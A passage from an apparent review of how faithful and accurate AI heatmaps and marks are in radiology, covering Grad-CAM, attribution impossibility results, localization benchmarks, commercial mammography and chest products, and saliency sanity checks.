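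These methods can produce different heatmaps for the same image even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 when the image includes either lung or both, and 0.1 when it includes neither. Covering one lung leaves the probability at 0.9, so an occlusion map made with lung-sized patches is blank. SHAP averages how much each lung raises the probability over both orders of adding them. A lung raises it by 0.8 if added first and by 0 if added second, so each is credited with 0.4 and both are highlighted. Occlusion measures how much the score changes when one region is covered and the rest is left visible, while SHAP divides the credit for the score among the regions. A radiologist who sees only the overlay can't tell which of these quantities the colour represents.

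The methods also disagree on real cases. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the colour in each heatmap was concentrated on the chest. In DenseNet-121, this measure correlated well between Grad-CAM and SHAP (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlation with the other two was only 0.06 to 0.45.

### When Grad-CAM colours areas the model did not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. Some networks don't average their feature maps, and their final layer has a separate weight for every cell. Grad-CAM averages those weights, which can make the heatmap highlight the wrong place.

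In a small example, one 2×2 feature map has the value 4 at the top left and bottom right, and 0 in the other two cells. The final layer has no bias and gives the top left a weight of 1 and the other cells a weight of 0, so the score is 4 and comes entirely from the top left. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by this average. Both corners therefore get a value of 1, although no value at the bottom right could change the score.

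Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. In the example, it gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. They proved that, for networks with a single final layer of weights, HiResCAM applied to the last feature maps highlights exactly the cells that raise the score. For networks with several such layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. In DenseNet, ResNet and other networks that average their feature maps, all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, so the two methods produce the same heatmap and the criticism of Grad-CAM doesn't apply.

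The guarantee also covers only the cells of the feature map, so it doesn't establish that the information in a cell came from the patch of image under it.

Draelos and Carin gave examples of the error in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, which the network had used. They chose these examples as illustrations and didn't report how often the error occurs.

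They also asked paid online workers to compare the two methods on 250 pairs of maps for everyday photographs. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object, so the maps that departed from the network's computation looked better to people. The workers were not radiologists, but the result is a reason not to choose a saliency method by how its maps look. Draelos and Carin reject intersection over union as a measure of whether an explanation is correct, because a faithful map of a model that uses a shortcut should overlap poorly with the object.

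Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the same weakness with the network whose final layers ignored the lower rows, so the bottom 24% of each image could not affect the score. The network still recognised photographs well, with the right label among its top five 87.0% of the time, but Grad-CAM put colour on the bottom strip. Several later variants, including Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, also use one weight per feature map. HiResCAM was the only method the team examined that doesn't. Grad-CAM had passed an earlier test that randomized a network's weights, so passing that test doesn't rule out this error.

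A radiologist would need to know a product's architecture to judge whether any of this matters for its heatmap, and vendors seldom disclose it.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

The problem raised in the HiResCAM paper affects one method and can be fixed for some networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. One of their examples is whether a user can tell from the attributions if the model's output depends on a watermark on an X-ray.

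The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

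The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses attributions alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting dependence in any given model that depends on the watermark, it can't guarantee more than a 10% chance of clearing any given model that doesn't. Answering "dependent" at random 90% of the time gives the same guarantees.

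An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a marker, with 0 for black and 1 for its actual brightness. In model A, the probability of disease rises from 0.2 to 0.7 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.7. In model B, it rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.7 over the whole range. With black as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both models, but a slight change from the actual brightness alters the output of model B and not that of model A. An attribution of zero doesn't rule out sensitivity either, because the probability could rise and then fall back to 0.2, and still be changing steeply at the actual brightness.

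Even without a guarantee over all possible models, attributions might be informative for every model that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On three sets of small images, SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and two simpler gradient methods all performed close to random guessing at finding spurious features and at predicting which way a change would move the output. On tabular data, LIME and the two simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better.

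It is unclear how far this carries over to radiographs. The image experiments used digits, clothes and small photographs, and each feature was a single pixel, whereas a radiologist wants to know about a region such as the marker or the heart. The theorem can be extended to groups of features, but the experiments don't test that extension. They also don't test Grad-CAM, which isn't one of the complete and linear methods the theorem covers. If a network averages its feature maps, the step from the maps to the score is linear, and attributions recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. But attributions for that step don't show how the network got from the pixels to the feature maps.

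*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated, as neighbouring pixels in a radiograph are. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. If the feature is ten watermark pixels and the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on them with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A developer or a hospital's testing team could do this before a product goes into use, but a radiologist reading one patient's image could not.

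### What a radiologist can check

Despite these limits, a heatmap gives the radiologist a location to check. The radiologist can enlarge the area, compare it with the other lung and look at the same place on an older radiograph. The location can also reveal an error, for example if the colour for a lung finding lies over the stomach.

A radiologist can see from the image whether an abnormality lies in the coloured area, but not whether the model's score came from that area. With a Grad-CAM overlay, the radiologist also has to assume that the model used the area because of the abnormality.

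Colour on the wrong organ reveals an error only if the heatmap is faithful. In the CT examples from Draelos and Carin, a radiologist who saw colour on the heart would have suspected a mistake the network hadn't made. Even when a faithful map has colour in the wrong place, it shows that the model had a poor basis for its finding, but the finding may still be correct.

A well-placed heatmap is less reassuring the more often false findings also have one. Suppose, as before, that software correctly flags 45 pneumothoraces and raises 95 false alarms, so that 32% of its findings are right, and that the colour lies in a plausible place for 90% of the true findings and 70% of the false ones. A finding with a plausible map is then right 38% of the time, and one with an implausible map 14% of the time. An implausible map is therefore a useful warning, but a plausible one should hardly change the radiologist's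 mind. If plausible maps were equally common for true and false findings, they would not help tell them apart.

Many false findings are likely to come with plausible heatmaps. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and it lies where a radiologist would look for one. A network that mistakes the fold for a pneumothorax would therefore highlight a plausible location.

### Where, but not why

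In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on heatmaps in medicine, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that a hot area on a chest radiograph contains both relevant and irrelevant information, and that the map doesn't distinguish between them. Readers tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.

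The formula for M supports the claim that a map does not show the reasons for a finding. The value 6 in the toy map came from a feature map with the value 4 and a weight of 1.5. A feature map with the value 2 and a weight of 3 would have contributed the same 6. If one responded to the edge of the lung and the other to a drain, the overlays would be identical. Adding up the feature maps removes the information about which pattern was present, and refining the colours cannot restore it.

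*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) shows heatmaps for a photograph of a husky that look much the same whether they were meant to explain the correct label or the label "transverse flute". This doesn't happen with every method and image. Zhou and colleagues found that the highlighted area changed with the label, from the upper part of a building for "dome" to the lower part for "palace". But several lung findings can occupy the same place on a radiograph, and in that case even a class-specific map can't help the radiologist choose between them.

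The claim that readers supply their own reasons is about psychology and needs experiments to test it. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. Supplying one's own reasons isn't always harmful, though. A radiologist who sees the lung's edge in the coloured area and reports a pneumothorax has good grounds for the report, whatever the model responded to. The harm arises when the edge is doubtful and the radiologist assumes that the software recognised it too, because the colour then seems to confirm an interpretation that came only from the radiologist.

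Ghassemi and her co-authors concluded that current explanation methods can't provide assurance about an individual patient's result. They are right if assurance means showing that the result is correct, but a probability or an AUROC can't show that either, and weaker evidence would still be useful. In the pneumothorax example, a misplaced map lowered the chance that the finding was right from 32% to 14%, but didn't rule it out. A reader can therefore treat an implausible map as a warning, though a plausible map doesn't prove that the finding is right.

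Rudin went further and argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can understand from the start, because a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. That reason only partly applies to CAM. In a network that averages its feature maps, the complete map breaks down the last step exactly, but the earlier layers remain opaque. The practical objection is harder to dismiss. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, observe in *Position* that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them.

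### Pointers and tested accuracy

One reply to these objections is that a mark doesn't have to explain anything. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that clinicians need not understand every step of a network if they can check its output by eye, as they can with an outline of an organ. By the same reasoning, a mark has served its purpose once it leads a radiologist to see a nodule, even if the model found the nodule in a strange way.

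The reply works for findings that a radiologist can confirm or reject by looking closely, but not for those the radiologist can't settle from the image, such as a suspicious area on a mammogram that needs a biopsy. A pointer has to be in the right place but doesn't have to be faithful to the model, so a trained mark is a better candidate than a Grad-CAM overlay with cells 35 mm wide. A vendor who defends a heatmap as a pointer gives up the claim that it shows how the model reached its result.

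*Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), by Alex John London, questioned the demand for explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs because trials showed they worked, even when nobody understood how. London argued that AI should likewise be accepted on the basis of tested accuracy and reliability, which matter more than whether anyone can explain its decisions.

This is persuasive as advice on whether to adopt a product, and Ghassemi and her co-authors also recommend thorough validation over explanation. It is less complete as advice to a radiologist reading one image, since test results don't identify which findings are false. Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital if the model relied on a shortcut. Heatmaps may help developers find such shortcuts before the product is sold, because developers can look through hundreds of maps for colour on markers and drains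 without needing any single map to be conclusive.

London's standard can apply to the heatmap as well as to the model. Doctors may use a drug without knowing how it works if trials have shown a benefit, and radiologists could use a heatmap on the same condition.

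## Comparisons of AI marks with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) is the best-known comparison of heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on chest radiographs. In it, Adriel Saporta and colleagues scored heatmaps and radiologists against the same outlines.

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten findings on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Saporta and colleagues published the outlines as CheXlocalize, whose test set has 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings under the same instructions. Radiologists disagree about where a finding ends, so the second group's score against the first group's outlines shows how well a heatmap could reasonably do.

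The team trained three types of convolutional network (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) on image-level labels. They applied seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, so they compared that combination with the three radiologists.

On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. These differences are relative, so if radiologists reached an IoU of 0.50, a heatmap 24% worse would reach 0.38. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the absolute hit rates for nine of the ten findings, excluding support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The radiologists' point fell inside the reference outline 80.1% of the time, and Grad-CAM's hottest point did so 59.9%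 of the time.

Grad-CAM's performance relative to the radiologists varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76.2% lower than theirs. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists, but its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding.

Part of the reason may be that the radiologists drew smaller outlines. Qiu found that the three benchmark radiologists' outlines were typically only 68% as large as the reference outlines. An outline of that size can't have an IoU above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference. When the reference outline is generous, a heatmap's broad patch can score higher than a radiologist's outline without locating the finding more accurately, especially if the finding has vague edges.

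The results for support devices show that good classification implies little about location. The network recognised the devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.355, so the hottest point missed the device in almost two thirds of cases. A catheter is long and thin, so the peak of a coarse map can easily fall beside it. Qure.ai's boxes showed the same pattern for hardware.

Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and complex shapes, as one would expect from a map with cells several centimetres wide. The maps are therefore worst at findings such as small nodules, where a pointer would help most.

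Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. *LENS*, a mammography network trained on image-level labels, also located them better when its predictions were correct. On 193 mammograms with radiologists' boxes, the hottest point fell inside a box for 86.5% of the correct predictions and 36.5% of the wrong ones. A misplaced map may therefore be a useful warning, though this wasn't tested for false alarms on normal breasts, since all 193 mammograms contained an annotated abnormality.

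The benchmark can't establish why a heatmap is in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues point out that the network may have relied on the wrong area, or it may have relied on the right area and the saliency method failed to show it.

The choice of network can greatly affect how well heatmaps locate a lesion, even when the labels stay the same. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, asked a radiologist to judge 150 maps on CT and MRI scans without knowing which model had produced them. Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet highlighted the right slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none. Maps based on a transformer's attention weights highlighted the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57. Neither model was trained with lesion locations drawn on the scans. The transformer's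 maps were still poor at locating torn knee cartilage, highlighting the right slice in 47 of 50 scans but the tear itself in only 3.

### What a moved box can score

A heatmap can score well even if the network hasn't detected the abnormality. The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal radiograph, so a large box in the middle of the image will overlap an enlarged heart. Qiu measured how much of a score comes from this kind of overlap. He turned each heatmap into a box and made three controls by moving the box without resizing it. One control shifted the box, another put it in a random place and the third put it at the centre of the image. For each finding, he compared the heatmap with the control that scored highest.

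Researchers working on everyday photographs already used such controls, but Qiu found no earlier study that had applied them to chest radiographs. He used 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14, covering eight findings. A single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding. Qiu measured overlap both as IoU and as the share of the predicted box that lay inside the radiologist's. He counted a prediction as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box reached 0.1, a lenient threshold.

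With DenseNet-121 and IoU, average accuracy over the eight findings was 0.484 for CAM and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. The moved boxes, which were the same size but did not depend on the heatmap's position, scored 0.371 and 0.363, or roughly three quarters of CAM's score and two thirds of Grad-CAM's.

One of Qiu's overlap measures was the share of CAM's box that lay inside the radiologist's. On this measure, a fixed box scored the maximum of 1.0 for an enlarged heart. No heatmap could do better, so he set that finding aside. Of the other seven findings, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the moved box on only two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure.

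That count is strict because Qiu trained each network three times and credited a heatmap with a finding only if it clearly outperformed its comparison in all three runs, after correcting for the number of findings tested. A heatmap that missed this standard may still contain some information about location, as with lung nodules. Grad-CAM was correct for only 13% of them, but in each run its box found 7 to 10 nodules that the moved box missed, and the reverse never happened. That is still far too little information for a radiologist to rely on.

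The results were no better on CheXlocalize, where Qiu converted the radiologists' outlines into 2,744 boxes. The average share of the predicted box that lay inside the radiologist's was 0.5975 for Grad-CAM and 0.6064 for its control. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two are best treated as equal. CAM scored slightly higher than its control, at 0.6526 against 0.6059. Both methods clearly outscored their controls on two or three findings, so Grad-CAM's near-equal average doesn't mean that its position was uninformative for every finding.

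General-purpose language models that accept images can also score well by choosing a finding's typical position. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 by 8 grid over the CheXlocalize radiographs, told each model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. GPT-4 located an enlarged heart correctly 89.1% of the time by consistently choosing cells near the centre. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), it beat Grad-CAM by 92.3% to 81.8%. But it averaged only 39.1% over all nine findings, because a fixed guess doesn't work for findings that can be anywhere in the lungs.

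GPT-5, which Gosai and colleagues tested within a month of its release in August 2025, reached 49.7%. A radiologist judged 6.3% of its answers anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's, so a reader could recognise fewer of its errors from anatomy alone. Most of GPT-5's misses touched the finding or lay somewhere the finding could have been. Newer models may well locate findings correctly more often, but if their remaining errors also become more plausible, readers will find each error harder to spot.

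To check whether his control was too hard to beat, Qiu applied the same test to the CheXlocalize radiologists. He treated the three benchmark radiologists' boxes as predictions and the other two radiologists' boxes as the target. Measured by IoU, the benchmark radiologists' boxes scored higher than moved copies of those boxes on seven of eight findings.

This result depends on the set-up. When Qiu swapped the two groups, the radiologists won on four of eight findings, only one more than CAM. With a single box around all parts of a finding, they won on five of seven, or four of seven after swapping, while CAM and Grad-CAM won on two. The comparison also favours the radiologists a little because it includes only the 1,294 cases that both groups marked. The radiologists still did better than the heatmaps in every version, so it is possible to beat the control, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

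### How box size and cut-offs change the score

A higher cut-off gives a smaller box from the same heatmap. The table shows how the cut-off affected Qiu's results on ChestX-ray14. The last three columns give the share of the 984 boxes for which the prediction reached the stated IoU.

| Heatmap | Cut-off, as a share of the map's range | Median size relative to radiologist's box | IoU of 0.1 | IoU of 0.25 | IoU of 0.5 |
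|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 50% | 5.92 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| CAM | 75% | 1.45 | 58.6% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 2.80 | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 65% | 1.36 | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |

Raising the cut-off improved CAM's result by about six percentage points under the lenient criterion but reduced it by more than half under the strict one. The strict result probably falls because large findings, such as an enlarged heart, are the most likely to reach an IoU of 0.5, and the higher cut-off shrinks the box so that it no longer covers them. If a study reports only one cut-off and one criterion, that choice can therefore make the same heatmaps look better or worse.

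Comparisons between methods are just as sensitive to the cut-off. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map (CAM) by a second map showing how unusual each part of the image is. On CheXlocalize, at the usual cut-off and an IoU of 0.1, PACE was 5.6 percentage points worse than CAM. After Qiu adjusted the cut-offs so that both methods drew boxes of similar size, PACE was 1.3 points better, a difference that was not significant.

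The measured accuracy also depends on the rule for drawing the box. The usual rule puts it around the largest connected coloured area. Qiu also tried a box around everything above the cut-off and one around the area that contains the hottest point. On ChestX-ray14, the choice of rule changed CAM's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, Grad-CAM's by 1.2 and PACE's by 21.6. PACE scored clearly higher than both under the usual rule, but lower than both under the other two. CAM and Grad-CAM usually produce one broad patch, while PACE produces several separate ones, so its accuracy depends heavily on which patches the box includes.

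Qiu computed the map of unusual areas by comparing each patch of a radiograph with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs, using a network trained without disease labels. The map's average accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.484 for CAM and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore be placed about as accurately as a standard heatmap without containing any information about which disease is present.

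PACE also shows that a heatmap can localize findings better but be less faithful to the classifier. Under the usual rule, it matched the radiologists' boxes best at lenient criteria, but it agreed least of the three maps with an occlusion map of the classifier.

### Commercial marks on mammograms

The marks in commercial products differ from the output of saliency methods applied to research networks. The most detailed evidence on these products comes from mammography, where biopsies establish where the cancer is.

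*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 1,200 breasts from the British screening programme's quality-assurance scheme, which selects difficult cases. Of these, 318 contained a total of 328 cancers. The researchers compared the software with 1,258 people who had read the same images. Lunit funded the research but took no part in it.

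The team scored the software and the readers in two ways. In the breast-level analysis, the software was correct if it gave a cancerous breast a score of at least 10 out of 100, wherever its marks were. In the lesion-level analysis, a mark scoring at least 10 also had to lie on the cancer in at least one of the two standard views. From the breast-level to the lesion-level analysis, sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5% for the software and from 87.5% to 83.2% for the average reader. The AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.929 for the software and from 0.878 to 0.851 for the readers.

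The small drop means that when the software flagged a cancerous breast, it had usually found the cancer. It did not mark 13 of the 328 cancers (4%). In five breasts that it correctly flagged, it missed at least one cancer.

In one of those five breasts, the software drew five marks, scoring as high as 47, but none was on the 8 mm cancer, which only 37% of readers had found. In another, the software marked a 17 mm cancer but gave it a score of 7, below the threshold. Its highest score, 15, went to an area behind the nipple that few or no readers had considered suspicious. The software was right both times by the breast-level measure. But a radiologist who trusted the strongest mark could have ordered a biopsy of the wrong tissue, and one who checked it and found nothing might have dismissed a woman who had cancer.

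Studies of Norway's screening programme found even better placement, but only among cancers the software had already scored highly. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examined Transpara's marks on 126 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening and the software had given its top score of 10. The marks matched the cancer's location in at least one view for all 126 and in both views for 79%.

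Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 cancers that both Lunit's product and a Norwegian research model had scored in the top 5%. Lunit's marks were correct in both views for 115 cancers and the research model's for 118. Only one cancer had misplaced marks from both models.

These figures probably make the AI marks look somewhat more accurate than they are. The reviewers could see the marks and knew where the cancer was when they judged whether the two matched, whereas Taib and colleagues used a program to check each mark against an outline. Selecting only high scores also leaves out the cancers that were hardest for the software to detect. The Norwegian figures apply when a radiologist is looking at a very high score in a woman who has cancer.

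### Commercial marks on chest images

Chest products have done less well on small findings. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product that displays heatmaps. They used radiographs of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs, a position that makes a pneumothorax hard to see. Each patient also had a CT scan within six hours, so the researchers could check the heatmaps against the actual location of the air instead of another reader's opinion.

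The heatmap highlighted 76 of the 114 pneumothoraces. Adjusted for patients who appeared more than once, its sensitivity was 61.0%. Sensitivity was 97.4% for air pockets more than 35 mm across and 44.9% for smaller ones. The software detected air in the upper part of the lung 69.5% of the time and in the lower part 37.5%.

A correct mark could still be incomplete. In one patient, the software detected a pneumothorax, but the heatmap covered a gap of about 5 mm at the top of the right lung and missed the air below the same lung, where the gap was 64 mm. A radiologist who relied on the heatmap would have greatly underestimated the size of the pneumothorax.

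CXR-AID is designed to detect nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax, but its heatmap doesn't show which of them it has found, so Nakamura and colleagues had to judge from the image which finding a coloured area was meant to mark. In one patient, the colour lay over a cloudy region that also contained a trapped pocket of air. They counted this as a miss because the heatmap did not separate the air from the cloudiness around it, although it could have counted as a hit under a simple overlap measure.

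Qure.ai reported results for individual marks when it applied for US clearance of qXR-LN, its second-reader software for lung nodules. According to FDA's *Indications for Use*, the software marks suspected nodules between 6 and 30 mm. Innolitics reports that it found 84.1% of the nodules and drew 0.18 false marks per image. Most radiographs contain no nodule, so false marks can outnumber correct ones even at this rate. If 50 of 1,000 radiographs each contained one nodule and these rates stayed the same, the software would mark 42 real nodules and draw 180 false marks, so fewer than one mark in five would be correct.

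False marks are more frequent on CT, which shows much more detail. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two products with two radiologists on 353 nodules and masses in 102 patients. The products found 80.2% and 89.2% of them and made 5 to 8 false marks per scan. The radiologists found more than 90% and made 1.6 to 3.6 false marks per scan. A radiologist using one of these products would have to reject several marks in a typical patient.

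### Reports tied to image regions

Some newer systems write a radiology report and draw a box on the image for each sentence that describes a finding, which developers call grounding. A reader can then check "small nodule in the left upper lobe" against a particular part of the image. Developers usually train these systems on collections that pair phrases from real reports with boxes, such as PadChest-GR.

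*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes a model that checks sentences written by other software. The model predicts whether a finding is real and where it should be. Its predicted boxes had a mean IoU of 0.49 to 0.57 with the reference boxes, and it told real findings from fake ones with over 90% accuracy.

Systems that learn from the text of reports can be much less precise. *RadPRISM* (2026) gives one such model's mean IoU on CheXlocalize as 0.455 for an enlarged heart, 0.290 for lung lesions, 0.232 for pleural effusion and 0.034 for pneumothorax. This order resembles Saporta's result for size and shape, since the heart is large and compact, while the air in a pneumothorax is often a thin rim.

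The published scores are hard to compare because developers define a correct location differently. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the reference exceeds 0.5. *EviGround-CT* (2026), a system for chest CT, accepts a location if the IoU is at least 0.10 or if the centres of the two regions are no more than 30 mm apart. Under that rule, a mark 25 mm away from a 10 mm nodule counts as correct even if it doesn't touch the nodule. The strict version of the rule still allows 20 mm between the centres.

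The reference boxes also differ. Chest ImaGenome, one of the collections used to train *CURE* (2026), links report sentences to anatomical regions. A system can do well on such data by boxing the correct part of the lung without finding the abnormality.

How an evaluation treats false sentences matters most for checking whether a report is right. When *EviGround-CT* evaluates generated reports, it averages the IoU only over findings with a counterpart in the reference report. If the software reports an effusion that isn't there, its box doesn't affect the average.

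RadFact, the scoring method described in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), separates errors of location from errors of fact. One score is the share of factually correct sentences that also have a correct location. Another is the share of all sentences with boxes that are correct on both counts. Suppose a report has ten sentences with boxes, eight are true, and six of those eight have well-placed boxes. Leaving aside findings the report omits, the first score is 75% and the second is 60%. The lower figure is closer to what a radiologist would experience, because the radiologist sees the false sentences too.

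Some of these tests are also very small. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* compared three report-writing systems on only 38 cases. To keep the comparison fair, it had to remove every test case that might have been in the training data of one of the systems.

### How far the poor results apply to trained marks

Saliency methods do poorly partly because they use coarse grids and labels without locations, and trained marks should avoid both problems. Nishanth Arun and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on drawn locations located pneumothorax and pneumonia better than all eight saliency methods they examined. Grad-CAM's 76.2% shortfall on lung lesions is therefore a poor estimate for a product with trained marks.

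The results for commercial mammography products support this. A cancer 13 mm across, the median size in the study by Taib and colleagues, covers about 1% of a 15 by 10 cm breast image, so a random point would hit it only about 1% of the time. The software put a mark on 96% of the cancers. None of the mammography studies used a control like Qiu's, but marking the places where cancers typically occur can't explain a result that good.

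It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from training on outlines. Lunit describes its marks as heatmaps, and neither Taib and colleagues nor Martiniussen and colleagues say how the company trained the model that draws them. The two kinds of study also differ in the organ, the images and the definition of success. Placing a mark anywhere on a cancer in either of two views is easier than achieving a high IoU on a single radiograph. A hospital needs lesion-level results for a specific product to know how well that product places its marks.

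Some weaknesses recur in commercial products. Nakamura and colleagues found that CXR-AID missed most of the small air pockets, and Qure.ai's boxes fitted hardware worst. Both results match what Saporta and colleagues found for small findings and complex shapes. Training on outlines may reduce these errors, but small or thin targets remain easy to miss.

### Plausible marks on false findings and correct marks that nobody can confirm

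A model trained on radiologists' outlines will usually mark a reasonable-looking place even when its finding is false, because it has learned where radiologists draw. Nakamura and colleagues found 19 false positives among 340 sides of the chest without a pneumothorax. Ten of the heatmaps lay on skin folds and four on bullae, which are air spaces within a damaged lung. The rest lay on medical devices, air under the skin or changes after surgery. The position of the heatmap would have given a radiologist little warning of most of these errors.

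Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammography examinations that Lunit's model and a research model had both scored in the top 5%, all from women who did not develop cancer in the following years. The reviewers could name a visible feature at the marked place in all but one examination. Calcifications alone accounted for 72% of Lunit's marks and 68% of the research model's. Such false marks are likely to be common in practice, because nearly 90% of the examinations in the top 5% do not show cancer.

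Earlier mammograms gave the reviewers evidence from outside the marked image, which helped them dismiss these marks. With earlier mammograms to compare, they rated 56 of 60 marked examinations as normal. Without them, they rated only 35 of another 60 marked examinations as normal and most of the others as probably benign, although they knew that none of the women had cancer.

Radiologists can't always confirm a correct AI mark. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) looked back at women whose cancer was detected by radiologists at screening and whose two previous examinations had received high AI scores. Four years before the diagnosis, Lunit's marks matched the later location of the cancer in 26 of 43 women. The radiologists who reviewed those 26 mammograms saw nothing, or nothing specific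 enough to justify further tests, in 23 of them. In the other 17 women, the AI gave a high score to a mammogram from a woman later diagnosed with cancer but marked the wrong place.

Koch and colleagues found the same difficulty with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result. Of 120 such cancers given Transpara's top score, the marks matched the location of 93. For 37 of those 93, the reviewers classified the screening mammogram as negative even though they knew where the cancer had later appeared. A radiologist who inspected the marked area at the time would probably have seen no reason to recall the woman and dismissed a correctly placed mark.

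## Tests of whether the map follows the model

A heatmap can cover an abnormality and still have nothing to do with the model that reported it. An edge detector, for example, is a simple, untrained program that brightens every sharp transition in an image. On a radiograph of a pneumothorax, it could highlight the thin line of the lung's edge. A radiologist who saw that line light up beside a model's score of 0.82 might conclude that the model had recognised it, even though the program would draw the same line if the score were 0.02.

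Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps of everyday photographs with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. Comparing a map with radiologists' outlines can't show whether the map reflects the model or only the edges in the image, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the model or the image.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

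Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that describes the trained network should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess on new images. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A map that stayed the same after such training would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

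Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map, produced nearly the same maps after the team randomized the weights. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so bright parts of the image show through regardless of the gradients. With a black baseline, the ribs and heart on a radiograph should show through too.

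The test is easy to pass, because any map that uses the final weights will normally change when those weights do. In the toy network described earlier, the weights of 1.5 and −0.5 put all the colour at the top left, and swapping them would move it to the top right and bottom left. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the effect on 200 chest radiographs in 2026. After they randomized the final layer, the average correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for a DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for a vision transformer.

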